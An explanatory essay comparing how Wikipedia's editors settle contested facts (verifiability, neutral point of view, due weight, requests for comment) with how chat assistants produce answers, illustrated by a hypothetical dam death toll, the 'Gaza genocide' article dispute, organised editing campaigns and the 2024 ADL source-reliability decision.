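# What chat assistants could learn from Wikipedia's handling of contested facts

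## How Wikipedia and chat assistants each settle what to say

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit in public. It has more than 300 language editions, and readers open its articles over 15 billion times a month, according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025). Staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, wrote that guide with a colleague at Northwestern University. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are commercial products that use a language model to answer questions in conversation.

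People take the same questions to Wikipedia and chat assistants, including questions about contested claims, which are statements on which reliable sources, or large groups of informed people, disagree. Wikipedia's editors argue over one shared text under written rules, and anybody can read the argument. An assistant writes a new text for each person who asks, and usually only that person and the provider have a copy.

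### The rules for article text

English Wikipedia has three core content policies, which editors read together: verifiability, no original research, and the neutral point of view (NPOV).

Verifiability means that readers must be able to check material against a reliable published source, however certain an editor is that it is true. In April 2024, Wikipedia's verifiability policy said that people must be able to check that information "comes from a reliable source". By the winter of 2025–26, the policy said that people can check that facts or claims "correspond to reliable sources", as quoted in a draft article for The Signpost, the newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers write about their project. The newer wording emphasizes whether the text matches the source.

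Every claim in an article has to pass this test, but only four kinds need a citation right beside them: direct quotations, material somebody has challenged, material somebody is likely to challenge, and contentious material about people who are alive or recently dead. Anyone may delete such material if the citation is missing, and whoever adds or restores it must supply one. Editors can still agree to leave out a true and well-sourced detail because it adds nothing, and those who want to include disputed content must persuade the others.

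Reliability is a judgement about a particular source for a particular claim. Editors look for independent publications with a reputation for checking facts, and they prefer peer-reviewed work in history, medicine and science where it exists. (They also keep a list of ratings for outlets that come up again and again.)

Wikipedia's no original research policy covers facts, allegations and ideas for which no reliable published source exists. It also covers what editors call synthesis, which is joining two sourced statements so that they imply a third that neither source makes. Wikipedia's *No original research/sandbox*, a practice copy of the policy page, gives this example: the United Nations exists to maintain international peace, "but since its creation there have been 160 wars". An editor could find a source for each half, yet joining them with "but" adds the editor's own accusation that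 the organisation has failed.

Risker (2026), in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, dates NPOV to February 2001 and calls it English Wikipedia's first policy. The policy's central sentence commits editors to representing "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias" every significant view that reliable sources have published on a topic. The version in *Mind Your POV* (Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein, 2018) differs from the 2025 version only by the word "of".

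In practice, the policy gives editors three rules. They should not state opinions as facts, so a claim that someone is "the greatest" should name who thinks so. They should not state seriously contested assertions as facts either, so where reliable sources conflict, the article attributes each version to whoever holds it. Nor should they state facts as opinions. Johnson and colleagues give the example "Scientists believe that the Earth is round", where the attribution makes a settled matter look open. Editors say that an article uses "Wikipedia's voice" when it asserts something without attribution, and many neutrality disputes are really about which statements should be made in that voice.

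The tests can conflict when nearly every specialist accepts a claim but one loud party denies it. The claim might count as seriously contested, in which case the article must attribute it, or as a fact that attribution would misrepresent. Editors decide by due weight, which gives each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources, regardless of its support among the public or editors. The article on the Earth therefore omits modern flat-Earth belief, while a separate article on that belief can cover it at length. Due weight doesn't push an article towards the midpoint between two camps, and it permits biased sources if they are reliable. For instance, a government's statement is excellent evidence of that government's position.

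Due weight is also the hardest part of NPOV to check, as Johnson and colleagues concede. A loaded adjective is easy to spot, but deciding whether a minority view deserves one sentence or four requires surveying the literature, and two careful people may survey it differently.

Editors decide how the policies apply by consensus, Wikipedia's term for agreement reached through argument. The consensus policy directs them to weigh the quality of the arguments, the objections and the existing rules. This fits a little awkwardly with another line in the NPOV policy, under which editor consensus cannot override neutrality. Larry Sanger, who co-founded the site and left in 2002, quotes the 2026 wording of that line and doubts that editors follow it in practice. In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, he also doubts that an agreement needing enforcement is an agreement at all. In the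 comments under Risker's article, the editor ToBeFree complained that consensus building "often ends up as a vote". The objection has force because, although editors cannot vote neutrality away, they decide case by case what it means, and no higher authority on the site checks their answer.

These rules apply to only one edition. Other editions have their own rules or no written ones. Johnson and colleagues counted 126 language editions with a formal NPOV page. The short common standard Risker was presenting is for the smaller editions and went up for discussion on 17 June 2026. Risker noted that English Wikipedia already met it.

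### One disputed sentence

Suppose that a dam at Brannock failed in 1931 and the official inquiry counted 212 dead. Decades later, a historian writing for a university press used parish burial records to include labourers who had never appeared on the company's payroll, and counted about 400. The Wikipedia article opens by stating in Wikipedia's voice that the failure killed 212 people, with a footnote to the inquiry.

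An editor, Ana, changes the figure to "about 400" and cites the book. The software saves her version alongside the old one in the revision history, a public, dated list of every version of the page. Pavalanathan and colleagues, who worked from 2.7 million versions of 7,464 articles, report that each comes with a revision number, the time, the contributor, the contributor's comment on the change, and a hash. The hash is a short code computed from the text, so identical texts have the same hash.

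A second editor, Ben, reverts Ana's edit, restoring the earlier version. Ana's text stays in the page's history. The hash of Ben's version matches the hash of the version before Ana's, and researchers use such matches to detect reverts automatically. Ben's comment, "official figure is 212", gives little explanation. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, once Ana has supplied a source that she believes in good faith to be sufficient, anyone who removes the material must give a specific reason, such as that the book is unreliable or doesn't support the number. If Ana and Ben keep reverting each other, they are in an edit war, and an administrator, a volunteer with extra powers, may block anyone who makes more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours.

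Ana should now go to the talk page, the article's public discussion page. As of May 2024, Wikipedia's dispute resolution page required real discussion there before nearly every later step, and arguing through edit comments didn't count. The talk page has its own revision history, which records the account name and time for each remark. Meanwhile, the article's history shows few or no new edits, so a reader who looked only there would miss the dispute.

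If the two editors cannot agree, they can ask for a third opinion, which suits a dispute between two people, or post on a noticeboard read by editors who know the sourcing or neutrality rules. They can also try the dispute resolution noticeboard, where an uninvolved volunteer leads the discussion. Nobody has to take part, and the volunteer cannot impose an outcome. Results are mixed. By mid-2020 the dispute resolution noticeboard had taken 2,520 cases, of which 2,134 ended with no success or failure recorded.

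Ana's stronger option is a request for comment (RfC), a public discussion open to all editors. She asks on the talk page whether the opening sentence should give 212, about 400, or both. A bot alerts editors who have signed up for such notices. Discussion typically runs for 30 days, after which an editor who took no part usually writes a closing statement summarising what the participants agreed and why. Here the closer might find agreement to give both figures, each with its source named, and to mention the missing labourers because the historian does. The closer could not choose the midpoint, 306, because Wikipedia's ban on original research permits simple arithmetic but not a death toll that no source has proposed.

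Someone then edits the article and links the closing statement in the comment. Ten years later, a reader who wonders why the article gives two figures can follow that link back to the argument. The decision is never final, because a new archival find would justify another RfC.

Suppose Ben had been running a second account to make his side look larger. That is misconduct, which is handled separately, through an administrators' noticeboard and, as a last resort, by the Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers whom editors elect. The Committee can issue binding decisions, up to a complete ban from editing, but it does not take disputes over the content of articles, so it could ban Ben but would not rule on how many people died at Brannock. Its decisions are public, and anyone can read the log of blocks. The public record is nearly complete, but evidence touching on real identities or harassment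 is sent by private email, and some trusted users can delete personal information from page histories.

Because the record is open, outsiders can test whether the procedure works. Pavalanathan and colleagues tested the banner that editors place on an article whose neutrality is in dispute. They found 6,512 articles that had received the banner at least once and used several existing word lists to count biased words before and after it first appeared. The articles had fewer biased words afterward, but editors whose wording others had corrected for neutrality kept using most kinds of loaded language as before, even after a talk-page conversation about it. The improvement seems to come from many people watching one text, and hardly at all from individual editors learning to write more neutrally. Word lists measure only tone, and an article that buried the historian's figure in a footnote would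 still pass, so the study gives no evidence on due weight.

### How an assistant produces an answer

If someone asks a chat assistant the same question, how many people died at Brannock, the model has no stored article on the subject to look up. It writes its reply in small fragments of text, called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. Several influences shape those probabilities at different times.

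A chat assistant's answers depend first on its training data. The developer runs an enormous body of text, including Wikipedia, through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. If most of the pages that mention Brannock repeat the inquiry's figure of 212, the model will be more likely to give that figure, because its predictions reflect how often each figure appears in the text. This resembles due weight a little, but differs greatly because a hundred websites that copy one another count a hundred times unless the developer has filtered them out. The model also keeps no record of which page each figure came from. The makers of the leading assistants do not publish their full training sets.

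In later training, people, or other models standing in for them, compare answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. An assistant can pick up the habit of writing "estimates vary", or of naming one number with confidence, at this stage. Some companies publish rules for how their models should behave, but developers mostly do not publish the individual comparisons or the detailed instructions given to the people who make them.

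The system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the provider places before the user's first message. The provider might use it to ask for brief answers, or for several views on political topics. The provider can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model, so the same question may get a different answer later that day.

Many assistants also use retrieval, which means the software searches for outside documents while composing the answer and pastes passages from some of the results into the model's working text. If the search finds the inquiry but not the book, the answer will probably say 212, however well the model's training covered the historian. The answer often includes links, but it doesn't show the user which other pages the system found and didn't use.

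The answer also depends on the user. Asking "What was the official death toll?" is likely to produce one number, and asking "How many labourers did the company leave out of the count?" is likely to produce the other. Earlier messages in the conversation also affect the answer, as does anything the product has stored about the user from previous sessions. A user who once mentioned a great-grandfather on the Brannock works might get a longer and more careful answer than one who hadn't.

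The last step is random sampling. Suppose the model gives 212 a probability of 70 per cent and 400 a probability of 30 per cent (real numbers may take several tokens, but the principle is the same). The software picks one of the two at random, using those probabilities. If ten people ask in identical circumstances, the chance that all ten get the same figure is 0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰, or about 3 per cent.

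A setting called temperature, T, widens or narrows the gap between the probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the 70 per cent becomes 0.49 and the 30 per cent becomes 0.09, which rescale to 84 and 16 per cent. As T approaches zero, the probability of the likelier answer, 212, approaches 100 per cent, so every user gets it.

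Due weight requires both figures in one text, which the RfC achieved and neither setting does by itself. When answers vary randomly, three readers in ten are told "400" as plain fact. The answers are proportionate across all readers, but each reader is misinformed because none learns that a dispute exists. Turning the randomness off makes the answers consistent but leaves out the historian's figure. An assistant can include both figures, and often does, but only if its training, its instructions or the retrieved pages lead it to do so.

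Users of a chat assistant can see their own prompt, the answer and any links, and can often inspect stored memories in a settings page. Some providers publish system prompts, but users cannot confirm that the published text is the one in use. Users normally cannot see the training data, the preference comparisons, the probabilities behind the reply or the answers that other people got.

An outside researcher can still get a fair estimate of what the assistant tells people about Brannock this week by asking it the same question two hundred times from fresh accounts. But the researcher can't find out this way what it told them last March. And if the tally shifts next month, the researcher can't tell whether a new model, an edited prompt or a change in the search results caused it.

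### Seeing, objecting and answering for it

In a talk at UMass Amherst, Heather Ford, who studies Wikipedia at the University of Technology Sydney, explained why such visibility matters. Ethan Zuckerman reported the talk in *Heather Ford* (2023), a post on his blog My heart's in Accra. Ford treats verifiability as a set of rights and responsibilities. Readers have a right to information with meaningful sourcing, and editors have a responsibility to say where their material came from. Academics usually cite to give credit, but Ford sees citation as a way to let readers judge accuracy, hold someone to account and, above all, change what is wrong. In her view, people can't challenge a statement if they don't know where it came from.

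She saw language models as a threat to that lever because they blend their sources into a single confident answer. She also warned that much of Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of structured facts, lacks meaningful citations. The talk dates from October 2023, and assistants show links far more often now, so her complaint about missing attribution applies less than it did.

Ford's own example suggests that sourcing is only part of the problem. Brian Hood, the mayor of a small city near Melbourne, learned that ChatGPT was describing him as guilty of a financial fraud, when he had been the whistleblower who exposed it. Hood knew the statement was false without seeing a source, but he had nowhere to take his objection. At the time of Ford's talk, he was considering suing OpenAI for defamation.

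Auditability, contestability and accountability are separate properties, and a system can easily have one without the others. A system is auditable if an outsider can find out what it said, on what grounds, and when and how that changed. It is contestable if someone who disagrees with a statement can challenge it and get a reasoned decision. It is accountable if an identifiable party must explain and correct its statements, and faces consequences for failing to.

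Suppose a city transit authority has a chatbot that answers questions about fares. If the authority publishes every answer each night, with the documents behind it, but ignores all complaints, the bot is only auditable. If the authority instead keeps no public log but appoints a reviewer who must answer each complaint with a reasoned ruling, which the authority can ignore without penalty, the bot is contestable, but outsiders can't see what it tells everyone else. If there is neither a log nor a reviewer, but a law makes the authority correct and refund any wrong fare that a passenger can prove in court, the authority answers for its errors. However, nobody can inspect the bot's record, and a passenger who merely disagrees with an answer has no way to challenge it.

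Wikipedia is strong on the first property and fairly strong on the second, despite the many noticeboard cases that ended without a result. It is weaker on accountability than its admirers tend to notice. Most editors work under pseudonyms, and they face sanctions for misconduct but not for getting a death toll wrong in good faith. The Wikimedia Foundation, the only body with an address and a budget, leaves editorial control to the volunteers. Johnson and colleagues describe it as stepping in only in rare cases, for legal or safety reasons.

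The pattern is nearly the reverse for an assistant. Its answers are hard to audit, and a user who clicks thumbs-down gets no reasoned decision. But every answer comes from a single identifiable company with assets, so Hood at least knew whom to sue. It was an open question whether a court would hold the company liable in his case.

| | Wikipedia | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Volunteers, mostly under pseudonyms, on one shared text | A model, afresh for each user, under the provider's training and instructions |
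| Who sees the text | Everyone sees the same article | The user, and the provider if it keeps a copy |
| What the log holds | Every version, with time, account and comment; talk pages and closing statements too | Conversations in private logs; no public history of answers |
| Who may object | Any reader, on the talk page; most can also edit directly | Any user, by feedback button or complaint, with no promise of a reasoned reply |
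| Who decides | Editors by consensus on content; administrators and the Arbitration Committee on conduct | The provider |

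## The dispute over Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article

English Wikipedia's editors have taken almost every step of that procedure in a long argument over whether to call Israel's war in Gaza a genocide. The war began after Hamas, the group that governs Gaza, led an attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people. *Who decides when genocide has occurred?* (Abels and Czopek, 2025) cites the Gaza health ministry's death toll of more than 70,000 Gazans by December 2025.

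Under the United Nations Genocide Convention, killing counts as genocide only if the killers intend to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Two people can therefore agree about every death in Gaza and still disagree about whether the killing is genocide. Israel denies that it is, and the International Court of Justice has yet to decide the case South Africa brought against Israel in December 2023.

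### The renaming in 2024

A volunteer created the article on 29 December 2023, according to The Signpost. By the following spring its title was "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza", which no longer fitted a war that had run well into 2024. On 3 May an editor opened a requested move, the procedure for changing a title, which works much like an RfC. The three new titles on offer were "Gaza genocide question", "Gaza genocide accusation" and "Gaza genocide". Editors could use only one title, whereas they can give two death tolls side by side in an article's text.

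Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article "Gaza Genocide"* (2024) sets out the arguments over the title. Supporters of the title said reliable sources used "Gaza genocide" more than any other name. They cited a Holocaust historian who saw a consensus among genocide scholars and a professor who saw one among human rights lawyers. They also cited a Brookings poll in which a third of Middle East scholars called Israel's actions genocide and 41 per cent chose "major war crimes akin to genocide". The poll was weak evidence of consensus, since about two-thirds of those scholars did not choose "genocide". Opponents cited academics who rejected the charge and Wikipedia's rule against titles that pass judgement.

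Joe Roe, an uninvolved editor, closed the discussion after about two months. He counted 32 editors for "Gaza genocide", 26 for "Gaza genocide accusation" and 23 for "Gaza genocide question", with some backing more than one title. When another editor queried the result, Roe put the split at about 31 to 27 in favour of "Gaza genocide" over the two alternatives.

That is 53 per cent, which critics thought was too small a majority. Roe replied that he had considered the arguments as well as the number of people on each side. He gave less weight to comments such as "there is no Gaza genocide", which cited no policy, and he found more of them among the opponents. He judged that nobody had convincingly rebutted the supporters' analysis of the sources. He found no consensus on whether the title broke the neutrality rule. The comments are still on the talk page, so anyone who suspects that Roe assessed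 them unfairly can check.

Roe did not find that Israel was committing genocide. Several supporters had argued that a title can mention a phrase without asserting it, as "Extraterrestrial life" does. The article's first sentence still attributed the charge to experts, governments, UN agencies and non-governmental organisations. Ynetnews' *Amid Gaza war, Wikipedia editors conclude Israel guilty of genocide* nevertheless said that the editors "now consider this a settled fact".

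### From a name to an assertion

The distinction between mentioning genocide and asserting it did not last. In the autumn of 2024, editors held a request for comment on whether to add Gaza to the article "List of genocides", and they added it that November. An entry in that list is much harder to explain as a mere mention.

Participants relied on a survey of expert opinion that editors had begun during the renaming and kept at the top of the talk page. Two editors told Jewish Journal that some entries should not count. One was an opinion article in Le Monde whose author, a sociologist, had quoted an activist. Another was an interview with Anadolu Agency, a Turkish state outlet that Wikipedia treats as generally unreliable on such subjects.

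For a time Wikipedia was inconsistent. Its list of genocides included Gaza, while its "Gaza genocide" article, as quoted in *'It's not close'*, a news report from that November, still opened by naming those who "have accused Israel".

Editors rewrote that opening during the following year, and by November 2025 the first sentence defined the Gaza genocide as "the ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza by Israel, according to Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias*. The rest of the paragraph listed the acts involved and the bodies that had recognised them as genocide, including a UN commission of inquiry and the International Association of Genocide Scholars.

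Some editors had accepted the title on the grounds that it asserted nothing, and that argument could not be made for the new sentence. But the published evidence had also changed. The UN commission did not report until 2025, and Abels and Czopek write that in the same year human rights organisations and some genocide scholars concluded that the campaign amounted to genocide. An editor could have opposed the sentence in 2024 and supported it a year later while applying the same principles.

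### Wales's statement

On 28 October 2025, an editor protected the page during an edit war. The Verge's *Wikipedia co-founder joins editing conflict over the Gaza genocide page* reports that ordinary editors then could not change it until 4 November, or until they had resolved their disputes. Ynetnews' *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over 'Gaza genocide' page, citing anti-Israel bias* quotes the notice on the page that the lock "is not an endorsement of the current version".

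Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, posted a statement on the talk page on 2 November. He called the article a "particularly egregious" failure of neutrality because it stated a "highly contested" claim in Wikipedia's voice. He presumed its editors had acted in good faith, and said he was writing in a personal capacity, not for the Wikimedia Foundation. He also announced that he would lead a working group on neutrality that would look at other topics too.

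Wales proposed a new first sentence saying that governments, NGOs and legal bodies "have described or rejected the characterization of Israel's actions ...". This would have avoided taking a side in Wikipedia's own voice, but it would have created a problem of due weight. The sentence doesn't show how many bodies hold each view or which ones they are. It also leaves out scholars, whose opinions editors had been arguing about since May 2024.

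The day after the post, according to Wilmot's *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (2026), Walter Isaacson read the opening sentence aloud on CNN, and Wales called the article one of the worst he had seen in a long time. Wilmot also reports that an editor on the talk page told Wales to "show your homework and argue your position", adding that he was "just an editor". Wilmot attributes some of the anger to the time editors had already spent weighing the evidence. According to Ynetnews, some editors thanked Wales, while others accused him of giving in to political pressure.

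The description of Wales as "just an editor" was formally correct. The Signpost records that he gave up his special power to ban editors in 2022, and that founder status stopped including an administrator's powers in 2023.

In December, 42 advocacy groups wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation's board and the site's editors. Common Dreams reported that they accused Wales and Sanger of using their standing as founders "to bypass the normal editing and review process". The claim about procedure is hard to support, since Wales had posted on a talk page and the sentence he disliked stayed in place. The groups had a better point about influence, because few editors can take their objection to CNN. Outsiders on both sides also had reason to care about one sentence because, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says 'Gaza genocide' page lacked neutrality* (2025), chatbots take a large share of their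 information from Wikipedia.

Five weeks after Wales's post, editors extended the wording he had objected to into the introduction of the article "Israel". Until 11 December 2025, the introduction had mentioned accusations of war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. According to The Jewish Chronicle (2025), the version edited that day stated that after the October 2023 attacks "Israel began committing genocide against Palestinians in Gaza". Heller reported in *Wikipedia's Israel page now unequivocally states Jewish state is 'committing genocide'* that nobody had reversed the edit, despite extensive discussion.

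In late 2026, the first sentence of "Gaza genocide" is worded exactly as it was when Wales criticised it. Editors have added "state governments" to the list of those who recognise the genocide, and have noted that some on the list do so in a scholarly sense, not a legal one. Later in the introduction, they report Israel's denial, describe an "increasing consensus" among specialists, and note that some academics and countries challenge it.

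### Two readings of the neutrality policy

Wales's case rests on the rule that editors should not state seriously contested assertions as facts. People contest the claim of genocide on different grounds. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, denies that Israel tried to starve Gazans. Ehud Olmert, a former prime minister, has pointed to the blockade of aid as evidence of war crimes but, Gizmodo notes, does not call them genocide. Olmert's position suggests a compromise, in which the article would state the deaths, hunger and destruction as fact and attribute only the legal label to those who use it.

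The editors who defend the sentence begin with due weight. Israel is the accused party, and they argue that a denial from it, or from a state that backs it, does not show how specialists judge the evidence. In their view, a claim is seriously contested only if scholars are seriously divided. If scholars are not, an opening that just reports accusations and denials breaks the same policy's rule against stating facts as opinions.

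Both readings fit the policy's text, which does not specify how much disagreement makes a claim "seriously" contested, or whose disagreement counts. If one government's objection were enough to make a claim seriously contested, Wikipedia could not state the Armenian genocide as fact, because Turkey rejects the term. If a bare majority of scholars were enough to settle a claim, editors could state the majority view as fact when a two-year-old literature was split 60–40. Most editors would presumably reject both results, but the policy gives them little help in choosing a point in between.

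Wales later said, in an interview that GZERO Media (2025) published in December, that taking a side would require "nearly unanimity within the community". The policy contains no such threshold. If he meant editors, a small, determined group could keep almost any fact worded as an attributed opinion. If he meant experts, the standard is more workable, but still stricter than the policy's.

Editors who agree to follow the scholarship still have to decide which scholars to follow. International lawyers apply the Convention's test of intent, which is difficult to meet. The International Court of Justice held no state liable for genocide until November 2026, when it found against Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya. Many genocide scholars use broader definitions. The Middle East specialists in the Brookings poll might apply either the legal test or a broader definition.

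The editors' survey is a list to which people add the sources they find, not a sample of any of these fields. A former editor complained to Jewish Journal that the side with more people looking will find more sources, and that objection to the method is sound. A fairer survey would fix the journals and dates in advance and count every relevant article, including those that avoid the word "genocide".

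Some critics accuse Wikipedia of inconsistency. JNS, a Jewish news agency, compared the "Israel" article with the one on China, which mentions genocide only after nearly 7,500 words and then attributes the term to "some". In July 2024 there was also an article called "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Hamas-led attack on Israel", and a proposal to drop "allegations" from its title had stalled. The contrast is uncomfortable, but it proves a double standard only if scholars have written about the cases in similar terms, as an editor with experience moderating the topic told Jewish Journal.

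A deeper complaint is that the scholarship itself is biased. One veteran editor called Wikipedia's reliance on academic sources "a kind of closed loop", in which the encyclopedia presents prejudice in universities as neutrality. Larry Sanger makes a wider version of this argument. The moderator partly agreed, saying that people who complain of bias on Wikipedia almost always have a problem with the academic sources, so they should try to change those. The moderator read the rules correctly, but this answer comes close to saying that Wikipedia cannot help someone who believes a whole field has gone wrong.

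### Restrictions, sanctions and organised editing

The Arbitration Committee has imposed special rules on articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict since 2008. Today only editors with accounts at least 30 days old and at least 500 edits may edit them, and each editor may make one revert a day. These limits stop people from joining a dispute with newly created accounts, but they also exclude a historian who has a relevant book and no record of editing. The World Jewish Congress complained in March 2024 that the limits shut out many Israelis who know the subject well.

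In January 2025 the Committee banned eight editors from the topic. Press reports described six as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israeli. The Committee acted on their conduct and did not rule on their views or on the word "genocide". It also created a "balanced editing restriction", under which a sanctioned editor may make no more than a third of their edits in the topic area.

Organised campaigns are a harder problem. In 2008 The Electronic Intifada, a pro-Palestinian publication, released leaked emails from CAMERA, a pro-Israel media watchdog. The emails described a plan for volunteers to feign interest in other subjects until they were elected administrators, then use their powers against pro-Palestinian editors. At least five editors received lifetime bans. In early 2024 the Committee banned three editors over another pro-Israel campaign, in which one had urged colleagues to vote to delete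 or merge an article that called the Gaza war a genocide.

The pro-Palestinian side has organised too. In September 2024 Jewish Insider reported that members of Tech for Palestine, an advocacy coalition, had used the chat service Discord to list pages and request particular changes. The investigation attributed 260 edits on 114 articles to the group. That December the Committee banned two pro-Palestinian editors indefinitely and restricted three more for canvassing, or recruiting people to a discussion to sway it. In its own report, *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), Tech for Palestine alleged twenty years of attacks from the pro-Israel side.

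These campaigns exploit the fact that anyone who turns up can take part in a Wikipedia discussion. The sides in the renaming discussion differed by about four people, so five recruits could have reversed the count. A closer who weighs arguments offers some protection, but recruits can learn to cite policy. None of the findings against either camp shows that recruits decided the renaming.

The public record also revealed little about the planning. A revision history can show that five accounts made similar edits, but not whether their owners agreed to this by email or simply think alike. In the CAMERA and Tech for Palestine cases, people learned of the plans from private messages. The edit log then helped them find out what each group had changed.

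The Signpost's *19-page PDF accuses Wikipedia of bias against Israel* (2024) reports that the World Jewish Congress suggested requiring editors to use their real names, which might make collusion easier to detect. But The Forward reported in January 2025 that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was planning to identify editors whose work it considered antisemitic. Editors who expect to be identified for this reason have good reason to avoid the subject.

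Sanctions also leave the disputed text in place. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, complains in *Damage Done* (2026) that nobody has reviewed the banned editors' past work. Israel National News (2026) adds that the ADL's researchers found 19 active accounts shaping how Wikipedia frames Israel and Hamas. The ADL is an interested party, and editors had already rated it generally unreliable on the conflict. Still, the gap it describes is real, because the Committee does not rule on content and a banned editor's sentences remain until another volunteer changes them. That doesn't make the sentences wrong, and anyone can find them in the revision history.

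### What outsiders could check

*Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame* (Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones, 2025) reports that press coverage of Wales's statement began on 3 November 2025 with The National, a Scottish newspaper. Several outlets then wrongly reported that Wales had locked the page. Israel National News, citing the New York Post, wrote that he had "personally intervened Sunday to block user edits". Gizmodo also reported that he had locked it, and later published a correction. The page's public log dates the protection to 28 October, five days before he posted his statement.

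In its March 2024 report, the World Jewish Congress asked Wikipedia to create a feature for viewing the history of articles. The Signpost pointed out that this feature already exists. The request suggests that a public record may be of little use to people who don't know where to find it. Even those who find it still have to search through it, since Wales's statement is now in the twenty-second archive of the article's talk page.

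A reporter checking a rumour about a chat assistant's answers would have no log like Wikipedia's, which preserves the editors' reasons for preferring one sentence to another. But readers cannot determine from that log whether Israel intended to destroy a group, which is a question for courts and historians. Someone who reads all the editors' reasons may still side with Wales, or with the editor who told him to show his homework. Most readers see only the article's first sentence, which doesn't mention that editors once split 31 to 27 over the title alone.

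## Source ratings, and Larry Sanger's case against Wikipedia's neutrality

Editors on both sides of the Gaza dispute argued from published sources, many of which other editors had already rated for reliability. Because NPOV ties an article's balance to its reliable sources, whoever decides which sources are reliable largely decides what a neutral article will say.

Larry Sanger has built much of his campaign against the site he co-founded on that point. In June 2026 its editors banned him.

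### How editors rate a source

Most judgements about sources are small. Two editors might disagree on a talk page about whether a local paper is reliable enough to support a claim about a bridge, and settle it there. If an outlet keeps coming up, any volunteer can take it to the reliable sources noticeboard, a public page for such questions. Contested cases may go to a request for comment (RfC) with a fixed set of answers. One RfC in Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Noticeboard* (2024) offered "generally reliable", "additional considerations", "generally unreliable" and "deprecate".

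According to the Wikimedia Foundation (2024), the comments that count most draw on what other publications have reported about the source. Editors add recurring verdicts to the perennial sources list, a public table they started in 2018. It has hundreds of entries, and anyone can read the archived discussions behind them.

Editors can cite a generally reliable source for most facts without much argument. A generally unreliable one "should normally not be used", in the wording that JTA, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, quotes, and never for information about a living person. Deprecation is harsher. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page generally prohibits citing such an outlet at all, and names the Daily Mail as the first, in 2017, for "poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". (A separate blacklist deals mainly with spam.)

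A rating can depend on subject and date. Editors consider Fox News generally unreliable on politics and science, but not on other subjects. They rate the technology site CNET separately for three periods, the last beginning in November 2022, when it started publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

The ratings affect which citations stay in articles. Baigutanova and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, found that the median lifespan of a citation fell by more than two-thirds once editors had deprecated or blacklisted its source.

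Source ratings can also affect the balance of an article. Suppose ten newspapers have assessed a new housing law, five approvingly and five critically. If editors have rated three of the approving papers generally unreliable, an editor who applies due weight conscientiously will count only two approving papers against five critical ones. The critics will then dominate the article without anyone having broken a rule. Whether the article is biased depends on whether those three papers were inaccurate enough to deserve their ratings.

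### The Anti-Defamation League decision

Until 2024 the ADL was in the top category, with a note from 2020 that some editors considered it biased on Israel and Palestine. That April an editor opened a three-part RfC on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, antisemitism, and the ADL's database of hate symbols. More than 120 editors took part over two months. The discussion ran to over 650 comments and nearly 67,000 words, according to The Wikipedian's *Did Wikipedia "ban" the Anti-Defamation League?*

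Editors who wanted a downgrade pointed out that the ADL had begun to include many pro-Palestinian protests in its annual count of antisemitic incidents, and that its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, had claimed that student protests were Iranian proxies. The ADL's defenders replied that news outlets Wikipedia trusts regularly cite its figures, and that the critics had shown the ADL was biased but not that it had said anything false. Wikipedia permits biased sources, so this was a good reply, though an incomplete one.

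The administrator who assessed the part of the discussion on the conflict thought the critics had shown more than bias. The discussion contained, in the administrator's view, substantial evidence that the ADL had published misinformation about the conflict and not retracted it, enough to taint its reputation for accuracy on that subject.

Three editors, The Wordsmith, theleekycauldron and Tamzin, wrote the final closing statement, which The Signpost's *In the media* (2024) reprints. They accepted that bias does not disqualify a source, and found a "clear consensus" that the ADL is generally unreliable on the conflict. They applied the same finding to topics where the conflict overlaps with antisemitism, "such as labeling pro-Palestinian activists as antisemitic". On antisemitism elsewhere, they found too little argument against the ADL and ruled that editors can "roughly" treat it as reliable.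 They judged the database good enough to show that a symbol exists, but not to support claims about the symbol's history, because editors had found poor editorial oversight. The earlier finding that the ADL is generally reliable on other subjects stayed in place.

Much of the press missed these limits. Before the final statement, JTA reported that the ADL was now grouped with the National Enquirer and Newsmax. Unlike the ADL, those two outlets are deprecated. The Wikipedian called HuffPost and Rolling Stone a better comparison, since editors trust them on some subjects but not on politics.

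In a written reply, the ADL blamed a "campaign to delegitimize" it and complained that editors had ignored "point by point refutations" from its defenders. On television, Greenblatt called Wikipedia's process "a bit of a black box". That description fits the participants better than the process. The 67,000 words of argument and the statement of reasons were public, but most participants use pseudonyms, and the ADL had no way to learn what they knew about antisemitism.

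Greenblatt also argued that people should listen to Jewish groups about what antisemitism is, which touched on a real weakness in the process. Participants had argued over the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, which the ADL uses and which critics consider broad enough to stifle pro-Palestinian speech. A count of incidents that is accurate under one definition can be inflated under another, so some editors who thought they were checking facts were also choosing a definition. Deferring to Jewish groups wouldn't fully solve this, because they can disagree too. That January, news outlets had reported a revolt among the ADL's own staff over Greenblatt's statements.

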